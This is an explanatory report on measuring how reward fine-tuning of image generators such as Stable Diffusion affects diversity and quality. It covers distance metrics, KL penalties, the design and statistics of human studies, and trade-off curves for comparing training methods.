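$$S = \sum_i \left(\lambda_i^{\text{base}} - \lambda_i^{\text{tuned}}\right)^2, \qquad S_{\log} = \sum_i \left(\log \lambda_i^{\text{base}} - \log \lambda_i^{\text{tuned}}\right)^2$$

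The average image doesn't enter the formulas, so a change that moves every image equally, such as warmer colour, leaves the distance at zero, however large the move. If a base model has variances of 4 and 1 in two directions, halving the spread in both reduces the variances to 1 and 0.25 and gives $S = 9.56$. $S$ mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance, while $S_{\log}$ gives equal weight to equal proportional changes.

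Both distances ignore the directions of variation, so they are zero if a model stops varying the pose and varies the background colour by the same amount instead. Because the differences are squared, greater spread also counts the same as less, and only the eigenvalues show which has happened. The logarithmic version can be undefined for small samples, because a direction without variation has an eigenvalue of zero, which has no logarithm. Such eigenvalues must be dropped or given a minimum value. A set pooled over 40 prompts also includes the differences between prompts, so a new style that makes images for different prompts look more alike reduces the spread and affects the result.

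### No fixed exchange rate between reward and diversity

*Beyond the Dirac Delta* applies several of these measures to the same fine-tuned models. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator from 2022, on 45 common animals, and SD3.5-M on longer prompts with several objects and a setting. For both models, they used PickScore or HPSv2 as the reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore with GRPO raised the reward from 0.265 to 0.593. The tuned model kept 51% of the base model's DreamSim distance, 47% of its Vendi score, 41% of its distance in CLIP features and 20% of its recall. A claim that a model has lost half its diversity is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the measure.

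The researchers repeated each run with a KL penalty. The table shows each result without and then with the penalty, first for 40 test prompts and then for a larger test of 100 or 200 prompts.

| Generator and reward | Test prompts | DreamSim distance | Recall | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 40 | 0.380 → 0.415 | 0.199 → 0.295 | 36.9 → 43.7 | 0.593 → 0.550 |
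| SD 1.5, HPSv2 | 40 | 0.425 → 0.434 | 0.288 → 0.350 | 40.8 → 44.1 | 0.541 → 0.596 |
| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 40 | 0.376 → 0.401 | 0.069 → 0.083 | 36.2 → 39.1 | 0.735 → 0.741 |
| SD3.5-M, HPSv2 | 40 | 0.387 → 0.403 | 0.069 → 0.090 | 33.8 → 35.7 | 0.772 → 0.791 |
| SD 1.5, PickScore | 100 | 0.414 → 0.472 | 0.220 → 0.336 | 43.7 → 55.0 | 0.703 → 0.667 |
| SD 1.5, HPSv2 | 100 | 0.432 → 0.483 | 0.278 → 0.388 | 47.5 → 55.5 | 0.671 → 0.653 |
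| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 200 | 0.361 → 0.394 | 0.081 → 0.117 | 36.8 → 40.2 | 0.803 → 0.811 |
| SD3.5-M, HPSv2 | 200 | 0.348 → 0.373 | 0.023 → 0.038 | 31.7 → 40.2 | 0.737 → 0.752 |

(The paper gives the last two Vendi scores with the penalty as exactly 40.23 in both rows, which may be a copying error.)

In the top row, the penalty raised recall by 0.096 and lowered reward by 0.042. In the matching HPSv2 run, recall and reward both rose, but in the test with 100 prompts the reward fell from 0.671 to 0.653. On SD3.5-M, reward and variety rose together under both rewards and in both tests. The result also depends on how variety is measured. In the top row, distance in CLIP features stayed at 0.11, so by that measure the penalty lowered reward without increasing variety.

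These results show that a given gain in diversity doesn't always reduce the reward by the same amount, but they don't show that there is no trade-off. In the exact solution to the penalised problem, a stronger penalty never raises the expected reward. When it does in practice, the run without the penalty had not reached the highest reward available, perhaps because its training was less stable, so both reward and diversity could still improve. The paper lists only one training seed, so some of the smaller differences might not reappear in a second run.

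The penalty also restored little of the diversity that training had removed. In the top row, training had reduced DreamSim distance by 0.367, and the penalty recovered 0.035, about a tenth. This is partly because KL divergence rises only slightly when the range of images narrows. A tuned model that makes only a tenth of the base model's images, in the same proportions as before, has a divergence of just $\log 10 = 2.3$ nats. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* adds that training estimates the penalty from images the current model generates, so once the model stops making a kind of image, the penalty no longer pushes it back towards making that kind.

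### Fixing failures also lowers diversity

Measured diversity can fall because a model has stopped making mistakes. Wrong images tend to differ from one another and from the correct ones, so removing them brings the average distance down. If a share $q$ of the images for a prompt is correct, the expected distance between two of them is

$$D = q^2\, d_{\text{correct}} + 2q(1-q)\, d_{\text{mixed}} + (1-q)^2\, d_{\text{wrong}}$$

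Here $d_{\text{correct}}$ is the average distance between two correct images, $d_{\text{wrong}}$ between two wrong ones and $d_{\text{mixed}}$ between one of each. Suppose two correct images are 0.3 apart on average and all other pairs are 0.5 apart. A base model that is correct half the time has a $D$ of 0.45. A tuned model that is always correct has a $D$ of 0.3, which is one third lower, even though its correct images are as varied as before.

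Zhang and Liu tested how much this matters for the SD3.5-M checkpoint that Flow-GRPO's developers trained on GenEval and released. They mainly asked how many base-model images it takes to match one from the tuned model, but they also measured the average DINOv2 distance between images from the same prompt. They measured it once for all images and once for only the correct ones, using the 127 prompts for which both models got at least three of eight images right.

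| Skill | All images | Correct images only | Prompts with enough correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.30 → 0.23 | 0.30 → 0.24 | 49 of 50 |
| Two objects | 0.38 → 0.24 | 0.39 → 0.25 | 20 of 34 |
| Counting | 0.31 → 0.20 | 0.34 → 0.20 | 8 of 14 |
| Colours | 0.31 → 0.24 | 0.30 → 0.22 | 9 of 10 |
| Spatial relations | 0.39 → 0.22 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 7 of 33 |
| Colours on the right objects | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.38 → 0.27 | 34 of 59 |
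| All | 0.36 → 0.24 | 0.34 → 0.24 | 127 of 200 |

The distance fell by about a third over all images and by 29% over the correct ones. Removing failures therefore explains little of the overall loss, and the correct images did become more alike. Spatial relations, such as "a dog right of a tie", are probably the exception. For these prompts, the distance fell by 43% over all images but by 31% over correct ones, though the second figure is based on only seven prompts.

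The two columns cover different sets of prompts, which weakens the comparison. The 127 prompts are those the base model already handled fairly well. Measuring distances over all images for those 127 prompts would better isolate the effect of failures.

Images also became less varied for single-object prompts, even though the training set contained no prompts of that kind. No test prompt appeared in the training data. The starting noise is as varied as before, but the tuned network turns different noises into similar images.

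GenEval applies a fixed rule to an object detector's output and doesn't use a learned preference, so annotators' taste for a certain style can't explain the loss of diversity. The result fits the argument that maximising any fixed score concentrates the output, but it doesn't show how much variety training on PickScore would remove. The detector may still have influenced which kinds of images the tuned model produced, since separate objects on a plain background are probably easier to detect. For "a dog right of a tie", the base model usually drew a dog wearing a tie. The tuned model drew the dog and tie side by side on a plain background, in nearly the same layout for every seed.

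Flow-GRPO's developers trained this checkpoint with a KL penalty. Zhang and Liu also examined the checkpoint trained without the penalty. Its accuracy was almost the same, 92% compared with 91% under their strict rule, but it gave every image the same pale background and produced nearly identical compositions from different seeds. Diversity therefore fell both across prompts and within them, which the accuracy score doesn't measure.

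### When lower diversity is a loss to the user

How much a loss of variety matters depends on how many images a person sees and how much the prompt leaves open. A prompt such as "a red apple in the centre of a white plate" should give similar pictures. Someone who needs one good image of it may never notice the loss, unless they dislike the first result and try again, but a designer who asks for eight versions of a vague idea notices at once. Bhat, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Settle at the Mode!*, say that varied output gives people a choice and ideas for improving the prompt.

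For such users, the number of different usable images matters most. Suppose the base model gets four out of eight images right, with correct images 0.34 apart, while the tuned model gets seven right, with correct images 0.24 apart. These distances match the averages for correct images in the table above. If all the pairs in each set are equally far apart, the Vendi score of the correct images is 2.3 for the base model and 2.4 for the tuned one, so the higher success rate makes up for the loss of variety. For spatial relations the tuned model would do clearly better, because the base model gets only about one image in eight right. A user who wants pictures outside the tuned model's narrower range is still worse off, however many images that model generates.

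Images can lose diversity in ways that matter to people even if a general distance measure hardly changes. After fine-tuning on preference rewards, the faces in Mannering and colleagues' tests became younger and more often female. This shift may barely change DINOv2 distances, because differences in pose or background can outweigh differences in age. When a particular attribute matters, it is better to classify the images by that attribute and compare the proportions.

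The base model is also an imperfect standard for judging diversity. Bhat and colleagues show that FLUX.1-dev, without any further reward training, produces almost interchangeable pictures for "a portrait photo of a woman", so a tuned version could keep all of that model's diversity and still produce too little variety.

Higher diversity isn't always useful either, since random variation raises all the distance measures. CADS lowered the rescaled PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.265 to 0.232 and its HPSv2 score from 0.302 to 0.263, while raising the DreamSim distance and the Vendi score. Bhat and colleagues note that CADS often makes images match their prompts less well. In their own experiment on FLUX.1-dev, adding noise to the half-finished images destroyed texture and fine detail, whereas adding it to the network's internal features varied the images with only mild artefacts. Damaged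 images can differ as much as good ones, so an evaluator should compute diversity only over images that pass a check on prompt match and quality, and report the number that pass alongside the result.

A diversity measure also stops being an independent check once training rewards it. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* proposes DRIFT, which adds DreamSim distance to the reward but caps this term because noisy or poor images can score very high on it. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2, DRIFT beat the other training methods by an average of 27% on DreamSim distance but only 4% on the Vendi score, which it did not optimise.

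People can judge variety directly when shown several images from each model side by side. Jena and colleagues had 36 participants compare two ways of using a tuned model, one of which let the base model guide the early denoising steps. In more than 1,500 votes on diversity, quality and match with the prompt, participants favoured base-model guidance on diversity and quality.

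## Designing and reading human studies

When automatic measures disagree about whether training has made the images worse, people have to settle the question. But a human study can also miss the damage if raters see only one image from each model, if they say only which image they like better, or if the analysis treats 40 votes from one person as 40 independent opinions.

### Comparisons, ratings and questions

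Raters can choose between two images or rate each one on a scale. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, found arguments for both. Choosing is easier and tends to give more consistent answers, but a model can win just because the model it is compared with is weak, and studies with different baselines aren't comparable. Ratings avoid these two problems. After reward training, the base model with its usual settings is an obvious baseline, so asking raters to choose is normally better.

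Wording matters for either format. Otani and colleagues asked people to rate 200 captioned images, half real photographs and half from Stable Diffusion. One form asked about general quality on an ordinary five-point scale. The other asked whether the image looked AI-generated or real, and described each answer more precisely. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The second form raised alpha from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity and from 0.07 to 0.26 for match with the prompt. Part of the gain for fidelity may come from asking a different question, and asking whether an image looks real makes little sense when the prompt is for a cartoon.

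A single overall rating mostly measures appeal. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' data, people's overall judgement followed aesthetics closely and depended little on whether the requested objects were there. A tuned model that makes prettier pictures but omits half the objects could therefore get a higher overall rating. In *Alchemist* (2025), which builds a training set for image generators, trained assessors separately judge relevance to the prompt, aesthetic quality, complexity and fidelity (defined by the presence and severity of defects). Rating complexity is useful after reward training because some rewards lead models to produce simple scenes with empty backgrounds.

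Testing several questions separately also makes a false positive more likely. When there are no real differences, four independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive 19% of the time, so a team should decide beforehand which question counts most.

### Why variety needs sets of images

Suppose each vote shows one image from the tuned model and one from the base model. For prompt $c$, the tuned model's expected win rate is

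$$W(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{tuned}},\; y\sim p_{\text{base}}}\big[P(x \succ y \mid c)\big]$$

Like the expected reward, the win rate is an average over the tuned model's images, so it is highest when the model makes only the image most likely to win. If eight images are equally attractive, a model that makes all eight has the same win rate as a model that makes only the first. A study of single images therefore can't detect lost variety, however many votes it collects, and losing variety can even raise the win rate.

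To judge diversity, raters need to see several images from each model together and know what kind of variety to look for. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, using image sets with known answers built from ten pairs of a concept and an attribute. Some sets varied the attribute, some the concept, and some both. Only variation in the attribute counted as diversity.

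| Instructions to raters | Correct, sets of 4 | Correct, sets of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| The same, with the attribute named | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| Attribute named, and raters first count its variants | – | 77.9% |

The first row understates how well people judge variety. A rater could reasonably call a set diverse if it showed different objects in the same colour, but that answer counted as wrong because the attribute being tested was colour. The other two rows are more instructive. They show that larger sets are harder to judge and that counting the variants recovers most of the lost accuracy.

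Asking raters about only one named attribute of a reward-tuned model's images can miss a collapse in another, because nobody knows in advance which attribute will collapse. For example, raters who count poses may not notice that every picture has the same golden light. A safer approach is to ask a general question first and then ask about pose, background and lighting by name.

People may also call a set varied because some of its images don't match the prompt. *T-DIG* (2026), a method for varying images in a direction the user names, accounts for this with two win rates. Raters score sets of four images from 1 to 10 on variation and on match with the prompt. The first win rate is how often the new method's set is more varied, and the second counts only the cases where it also matches the prompt at least as well.

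### Prompts, raters and presentation

The prompts should resemble the intended use and should not come from the training data. Open prompts, such as "a portrait of a dancer", are best for showing lost variety, and prompts with several objects and colours for showing a poorer match to the prompt. Very hard prompts add noise. In Otani and colleagues' study, agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.41 for fidelity and 0.48 for prompt match on ordinary photo captions, but only 0.13 and 0.19 on DrawBench, which is full of rare words, misspellings and long descriptions.

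The choice of raters can change the result as much as the choice of model. Otani and colleagues gave the same task to four groups on a crowdsourcing platform, each with different entry requirements:

| Requirement | Median time per task | Alpha, fidelity | Fidelity, generated images | Fidelity, real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience on the platform | 12 s | 0.11 | 3.81 | 4.78 | 0.97 |
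| Also an English-speaking country | 16 s | 0.39 | 2.83 | 4.43 | 1.60 |
| Also a short skills test | 20 s | 0.37 | 2.71 | 4.32 | 1.61 |
| The platform's "Master" status | 25 s | 0.53 | 2.65 | 4.58 | 1.93 |

The fastest group saw half as large a gap between generated and real images as the slowest group did. This matters for reward training because raters can judge colour, contrast and composition at a glance, but need a closer look to notice a sixth finger or two merged objects. Hurried raters may therefore prefer the vivid, oversaturated images that the reward also scores highly, and the study would then repeat the reward's mistake. The table is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the groups differed in more than speed and the images came from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without reward training. A simple precaution is to have raters mark any faults before they choose.

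Expertise seems to matter less than attention. Parthasarathy and colleagues recruited AI researchers and compared some of their ratings with those of college students. The two groups' ratings had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute, though exact agreement (Cohen's kappa) varied from 0.34 to 0.7.

Raters shouldn't know which model made which image, and the software should randomise which image appears on the left. Raters also need a "no difference" option, so the win rate depends on how the researchers count ties. Suppose 40% of votes go to the tuned model, 30% go to the base model and 30% are ties. The tuned model's win rate is 40% if ties stay in the total, 57% if the researchers drop them and 55% if each tie counts as half a win.

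Majority voting also changes the win rate. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the tuned model's image, the majority of three raters chooses it 65% of the time and the majority of five 68%. Win rates based on majority votes, which *Alchemist* and *T-DIG* use, therefore look larger than shares of individual votes.

### Three studies of reward-tuned generators

In the user study by Jena and colleagues, participants compared plain DRaFT with Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which gradually shifts guidance from the base model to the tuned model during denoising. Both methods used the same four tuned generators, made by training Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL separately on PickScore and HPSv2.

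Both methods generated 50 images from the same noise for each of 40 prompts. A web page then picked a prompt and a setup at random, drew nine of the 50 images, shuffled the order and showed the two methods' images side by side. Participants answered three questions, on diversity, quality and match with the prompt, and could call the sets equal. The 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes. AIG won on diversity and quality and did not lose on prompt match, and preferences were consistent across the four setups. The paper charts these win rates instead of tabulating them, and its text reports no significance test.

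Participants could vote as often as they liked, so Jena and colleagues also computed the results with equal weight for each person. The pattern hardly changed, which shows that the most active voters didn't drive the result. Jena and colleagues took this as a sign that people agreed, but reweighting might also change nothing if half the participants always chose AIG and the other half always chose DRaFT. To measure agreement, several people have to judge the same images.

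The study supports AIG over plain DRaFT, but it can't show whether tuning did harm, because it didn't compare either one with the base model. The quality ratings may also partly reflect diversity, since participants judged both from the same nine images, and nine near copies may look dull even if each is well made.

Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study in *ImageReFL* and reported the numbers. They compared ReFL, which backpropagates the reward through a single late denoising step, with their own method, ImageReFL, which uses the base model for most of the 40 steps and a tuned model for only the last 5 or 10. The 20 participants saw a row of images from each method, in random order, and answered questions on diversity, match with the prompt and visual appeal. They could choose "no preference", and three people judged each pair of rows. The table gives ImageReFL's win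 rates.

| Question | SD 1.5, HPSv2.1 | SD 1.5, PickScore | SDXL, HPSv2.1 | SDXL, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More diverse | 74.0% | 74.1% | 68.5% | 77.3% |
| Better match | 51.8% | 56.5% | 70.7% | 60.8% |
| More appealing | 45.9% | 73.3% | 72.3% | 68.8% |

In the first column, people found ImageReFL's images much more varied but not more appealing. A single overall question would have hidden one of these results, so it helps to ask about variety and appeal separately.

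The third column shows a clear case of reward over-optimisation. With SDXL trained on HPSv2.1, ReFL had a higher optimised score than ImageReFL (39.31 against 37.00), but people found ImageReFL's images more appealing 72% of the time. Two held-out scores were also higher for ImageReFL, with PickScore at 23.54 against 22.96 and ImageReward at 1.519 against 1.475. Participants judged appeal from whole rows, so some of that 72% may reflect variety. The paper also doesn't explain how it counted "no preference", which makes the 45.9% hard to interpret.

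*PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used ratings instead. Its method speeds up reinforcement learning by cutting off denoising steps that no longer improve the image. Participants used sliders to rate images from 1 to 10 for structural faithfulness, aesthetic appeal, fine detail, semantic alignment and responsiveness to the prompt, giving 1,296 ratings per criterion. PAST had the highest average on every criterion, from both people and ChatGPT.

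The first slider measures how realistic and coherent an image's structure is, so it could reveal distorted bodies. But the last two sliders measure nearly the same thing, and none measures variety. Yan and colleagues argue that their method limits the loss of diversity, but they support this with sample images and automatic measures, not human ratings. The paper also doesn't report how many people took part or how closely their ratings agreed. Without this information, averages of raw ratings are hard to interpret, because one person may give a 6 to an image that another would give an 8.

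### How many votes are enough

To distinguish a true win rate $p$ from 50%, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of success, a study needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent votes. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks. For $p = 0.55$ it is about 780.

Votes from one person aren't independent, since someone who likes vivid colour will choose it again and again. If $n$ votes come from people who each cast $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between two votes by the same person, the effective number is

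$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Even a correlation of 0.05 means that win rates vary between people with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, which is plausible for matters of taste. The last two columns below assume this correlation and 20 votes per person.

| True win rate | Independent votes | Votes at 20 per person | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,904 | 9,563 | 479 |
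| 55% | 783 | 1,527 | 77 |
| 60% | 194 | 379 | 19 |
| 65% | 85 | 166 | 9 |
| 70% | 47 | 92 | 5 |

The last rows are optimistic, because five people can easily share an unusual taste.

Jena and colleagues collected 1,500 votes from 36 people, or about 42 per person. At the same correlation, these are equivalent to about 500 independent votes, enough to detect a win rate of about 56%. If the 1,500 counts each answer to the three questions separately, each question received only about 500 votes, equivalent to about 300 independent ones. Extra votes from the same people soon add little, because as $m$ grows, the effective number approaches the number of people divided by $\rho$. Here that limit is 720, so these 36 participants could not have supplied the equivalent of 780 independent votes, however many times they voted.

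Prompts have the same effect. If votes on the same prompt also have a correlation of 0.05, the 1,500 votes on 40 prompts give only as much information as about 310 independent votes. An easy way to account for both is to resample people and prompts, instead of single votes, when computing the margin of error.

Sorokin and colleagues collected 4,800 votes, at most 400 for each percentage in their table. With 20 participants and a correlation of 0.05 between votes from the same participant, each percentage has a margin of error of about 7 points. Nine of the 12 percentages are clearly above 50%, including all four for diversity. The other three, 51.8%, 56.5% and 45.9%, are too close to 50% to show a preference either way, although Sorokin and colleagues count the first two as wins.

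A win rate close to 50% doesn't prove that two models are equally good. When a paper reports that prompt match did not suffer, the confidence interval matters more than the win rate. An interval from 46% to 54% rules out a large loss, but one from 35% to 65% is consistent with either a large loss or a large gain.

### Agreement and reproducibility

Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation, mostly from conferences between 2017 and 2022. Only 20 included any human evaluation. Of those 20, 18 gave the number of images or prompts, four gave the number of ratings for each, and none reported how well raters agreed. Many used fewer than 100 samples per model, but in Otani and colleagues' own data, the ranking of competing models became stable only with more than 500 samples. The generators they tested date from 2023 or earlier, but the sample-size finding should hold for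 any models that are close in quality. The newer studies of reward-tuned models have fixed only some of these reporting problems. Sorokin and colleagues give the exact questions, the number of people and the number of votes, but no measure of agreement.

Albuquerque and colleagues show that high agreement between raters is possible. They compared five general-purpose generators, not reward-tuned versions, on 86 concept-attribute pairs, such as apples and their colour. Raters saw two sets of eight images, counted the variants in each and then chose the more diverse set. The 20 raters made 24,591 judgements, taking 32 seconds each on average, and their agreement (alpha) was above 0.8 for every pair of models.

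Their analysis also accounts for dependence between votes. They took the most common answer among the five raters of each comparison, combined the comparisons for each concept, and then tested how many concepts each model won. With 86 concepts and no ties, a model has to win 53, or 62%, for a significant result. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 ranked highest. They also used the human judgements to test the Vendi score, an automatic measure of diversity. With well-chosen image features, it picked the set that people found more diverse in about 65% of cases, and in 80% when the two models differed more.

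Even this careful description doesn't explain the total number of judgements. With five raters, ten comparisons per concept and ten pairs of models, 86 concepts would produce 43,000 judgements, well above the total. Publishing the raw votes would resolve such questions.

High agreement between raters doesn't make a study valid. Counting the colours of apples has a nearly objective answer, so people agree on it, but even perfect agreement on colour could miss that every apple sits on the same table. Agreement should be lower on appeal, where tastes differ. Agreement also depends on the unit of analysis. Parthasarathy and colleagues had only one rater for each pair of images, so they computed alpha over the ratings of each model. This shows that people rank the models similarly, but it doesn't show whether two people would give the same answer about the same images.

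### Public preference arenas

A preference arena is a public website where visitors see images from two unnamed models for the same prompt and vote for one. The site converts the votes into Elo ratings, which use the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model but in different units. A lead of 35 points corresponds to a win rate of 55%.

Arenas have far more voters and prompts than a small team can gather, and they compare a model with its current competitors. A team can also check its own raters against an arena. Parthasarathy and colleagues computed Elo ratings for 14 open models from their raters' votes and found a correlation of 0.87 with the ratings from ImgSys, a public arena. With only 14 models, the true correlation could be from about 0.63 to 0.96.

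This agreement shows that the two groups have similar tastes, and they may also make the same mistakes. Arena visitors usually see one image per model, give one overall verdict and vote as quickly as they like, so their votes can't show a loss of variety and may favour saturated colour. They probably also share the preference for attractive faces that Mannering and colleagues found even among people asked about fidelity.

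An arena isn't an independent check on a model trained on PickScore, because the web app that supplied PickScore's training votes worked much like an arena. Its developers did remove users who judged too quickly, as Jena and colleagues note. The Midjourney choices that Ma and colleagues used for HPSv3 raise the same concern. If a model rises in an arena after training on such a reward, this shows that the reward predicts this kind of vote, but not whether people would still prefer the images if they looked more closely.

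### A protocol for a small team

The following study needs 40 people for about 26 minutes each, if every screen takes 45 seconds.

1. Before generating anything, write down the main question, the smallest loss that would matter and the rule for ties.
2. Choose 200 prompts that the training didn't use, half of them open and half with specific requirements. Generate images with the tuned model and with the base model at its normal settings, from the same seeds, and don't discard any.
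3. Recruit people from outside the team. Start with a few practice pairs that have obvious faults, and decide in advance how many a participant may miss.
4. Show each person 25 pairs of single images with the sides swapped at random. Ask them to mark any faults first, and then ask which image has fewer, which matches the prompt better and which is more appealing. Allow "no difference" each time.
5. On separate screens, show each person ten pairs of sets, with eight images per set, all from open prompts. Ask which set is more varied, then have them count the different poses, backgrounds and kinds of lighting.
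6. Show 30 of the pairs of single images to five people each, spread over all the participants, and use these pairs to compute agreement. Use each of the other pairs only once, because a new pair adds more information than another vote on an old one.
7. Compute each win rate with an interval, resampling both people and prompts. With a within-person correlation of 0.05, the 1,000 votes on single images are worth about 450 and can detect a win rate of about 57%. The 400 votes on sets are worth about 280 and can detect about 58%. Differences between prompts make both tests somewhat weaker.
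8. Publish the exact questions, the screening rules, the images and the individual votes.

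## Drawing the trade-off curve and comparing ways to limit the loss

Held-out scores, distances and human votes all describe images from one version of a model. They can show that the model has lost fidelity or variety, but they can't show which of two training methods does less damage, because training with one method may have stopped earlier. A fair comparison needs several versions from each method, plotted as a curve of reward against quality or diversity.

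### Why a single checkpoint can't rank two methods

Suppose two teams fine-tune the same generator on PickScore for 800 steps. The numbers below are invented. Diversity is the share of the base model's average DreamSim distance that the tuned model keeps.

| Training steps | A: PickScore | A: diversity | B: PickScore | B: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.3 | 100% | 22.3 | 100% |
| 200 | 22.7 | 90% | 22.5 | 90% |
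| 400 | 23.0 | 78% | 22.7 | 82% |
| 600 | 23.2 | 66% | 22.9 | 74% |
| 800 | 23.4 | 55% | 23.0 | 70% |

Method A keeps more diversity than method B at every reward that both reach. At a reward of 22.7, A keeps 90% of the diversity and B keeps 82%. A reaches B's final reward of 23.0 after 400 steps, with 78% of the diversity left, while B has 70%. A looks worse in the last row, with 55% against B's 70%, only because it learns faster and was not stopped earlier. Comparing the methods after equal numbers of steps is also misleading, because B has more diversity in each of the last three rows.

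### Drawing and reading the curve

1. Choose one setting to vary for each method. Training steps take the least effort, because a single run can save many checkpoints. Other options are the weight of the KL penalty, which needs a new run for each value, and the scale of the weights that fine-tuning added, which needs no further training.
2. Keep the prompts, seeds, number of denoising steps and guidance the same throughout. Guidance alone can move a model along the curve. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, turning guidance up to 3.0 on a finished model lowered PickScore from 23.27 to 22.89 and raised CLIPScore from 29.63 to 30.01.
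3. At each setting, compute the optimised score, a held-out quality measure and diversity within prompts, all on the same images. Plot quality against the optimised score, and diversity against it in a second plot.
4. Compare the curves at a reward $r^*$ that both reach. If no checkpoint has exactly that reward, interpolate between the two nearest ones, with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ and diversities $D_1$ and $D_2$:

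$$D(r^*) \approx D_1 + \frac{r^*-r_1}{r_2-r_1}\,(D_2-D_1)$$

5. Resample the prompts to get a margin of error, and repeat the training with another seed if the curves are close.

In the invented example, interpolation gives A a diversity of 82% at a reward of 22.9, where B has 74%.

One curve dominates another if it is at least as high at every reward both reach, and higher at some of them. If the curves cross, neither method is better overall, and the choice depends on how much reward the user needs. These comparisons don't cover rewards that only one method reached. When a team varies two settings at once, the results form a cloud of points. The useful curve is the cloud's upper edge, called the Pareto front, which contains the points that no other point beats on both axes.

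Published tables often contain only one point per method. Two methods can still be ranked if one model has both higher reward and higher quality, because stopping its training earlier would normally have widened its lead in quality. If each model leads on one measure, the table isn't enough to rank them.

Because models with equal rewards can still differ in true quality, a method has to do well on both plots.

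### The KL penalty in practice

The most common way to limit the loss is to penalise KL divergence from the base model. No formula gives this divergence exactly for a diffusion model's finished images, so developers penalise the divergence at each denoising step instead. The sum over all steps is an upper bound on the divergence for the finished images.

With Flow-GRPO's stochastic sampler, each step draws the next image from a Gaussian. The network determines its mean $\mu$, while its variance $\sigma_t^2\Delta t$ depends only on the time $t$ and the step size $\Delta t$. The tuned and base models therefore differ only in their means, and the penalty for one step is

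$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \frac{\|\mu_{\text{tuned}}-\mu_{\text{base}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}$$

The means differ because the two networks predict different directions $v$ for the same noisy image. Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ for a constant $a$, and the penalty, as Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, derive it, then simplifies to

$$\mathrm{KL}_t = C\,\Delta t\;\frac{1-t}{t}\;\|v_{\text{tuned}}-v_{\text{base}}\|^2, \qquad C = \frac{(2+a^2)^2}{8a^2}$$ The same change in the predicted direction then costs 81 times as much near the end of denoising, at $t=0.1$, as near the start, at $t=0.9$.

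Liu and colleagues argue that this is a poor way to preserve variety, because the penalty is weakest in the early steps, which affect variety most. They generated images that shared the first part of their denoising and then diverged, and measured how similar the results were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. Early steps fix the layout and the subject's pose, while later ones mostly fill in detail.

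Even so, the penalty can preserve variety with only a small loss of reward. On DrawBench, Flow-GRPO raised SD3.5-M's PickScore from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it, according to figures that *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* takes from Flow-GRPO's developers. The penalty reduced the gain by about 9%, and the images kept their variety. The held-out scores barely reflect this benefit. ImageReward was 1.24 without the penalty and 1.28 with it, while Aesthetic Score was higher without it (6.15 against 5.92).

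The penalty's larger drawback is longer training. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained SD3.5-M on GenEval for 2,000 steps and reached an accuracy of 0.95 without a penalty but only 0.81 with one. *Flow-GRPO* reached 0.95 with a penalty, so the penalty probably slows learning more than it lowers the final reward. It also requires running the base network alongside the tuned one during training.

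Developers must choose the penalty weight before training, and a weight that works for one generator can fail on another. Jena and colleagues added the penalty to DRaFT and tested eight weights from 0.1 to 50. SDXL produced its best images at a weight of 10. Stable Diffusion 1.4, a smaller model, broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Each run took 32 GPU-hours on H100s, so the eight runs for one curve, covering one generator and one reward, took 256 GPU-hours.

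Their penalty is also probably weaker than Flow-GRPO's. To keep training stable and reach high rewards, they computed gradients for both the reward and the penalty only through the last denoising step. The penalty still affects the early steps somewhat, because the network uses the same weights at every step, but it doesn't constrain them directly. Their curves are therefore weak evidence against a penalty that covers all steps. However, *Beyond the Dirac Delta* used such a penalty in one run and recovered only about a tenth of the lost DreamSim distance.

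### Scaling down the fine-tuned weights

A simpler limiter works after training. A user can apply only part of the addition $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ that LoRA learned for the base weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

Setting $s=0$ gives the base model, and $s=1$ gives the fully tuned one. Generating images at several values of $s$ gives a trade-off curve from one training run, and each image takes no longer to produce than before.

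Jena and colleagues show that scaling is roughly equivalent to training with a penalty on changes to the weights. If the training loss is quadratic around the tuned weights, a penalty of strength $\alpha$, weighted by the loss's curvature, moves the optimum to $s = 1/(1+\alpha)$, so halving the addition corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. The argument is only approximate, because a real loss is unlikely to stay quadratic all the way back to the base model.

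In their plots, scaling tended to beat the KL penalty for models trained on PickScore but seemed to do worse than it for models trained on HPSv2, so the plots don't support a general ranking of the two. Like the KL penalty, scaling also limits the effect of reward training at every denoising step, including the late ones, where the high-reward style could do little harm to variety.

### The base model first, the tuned model last

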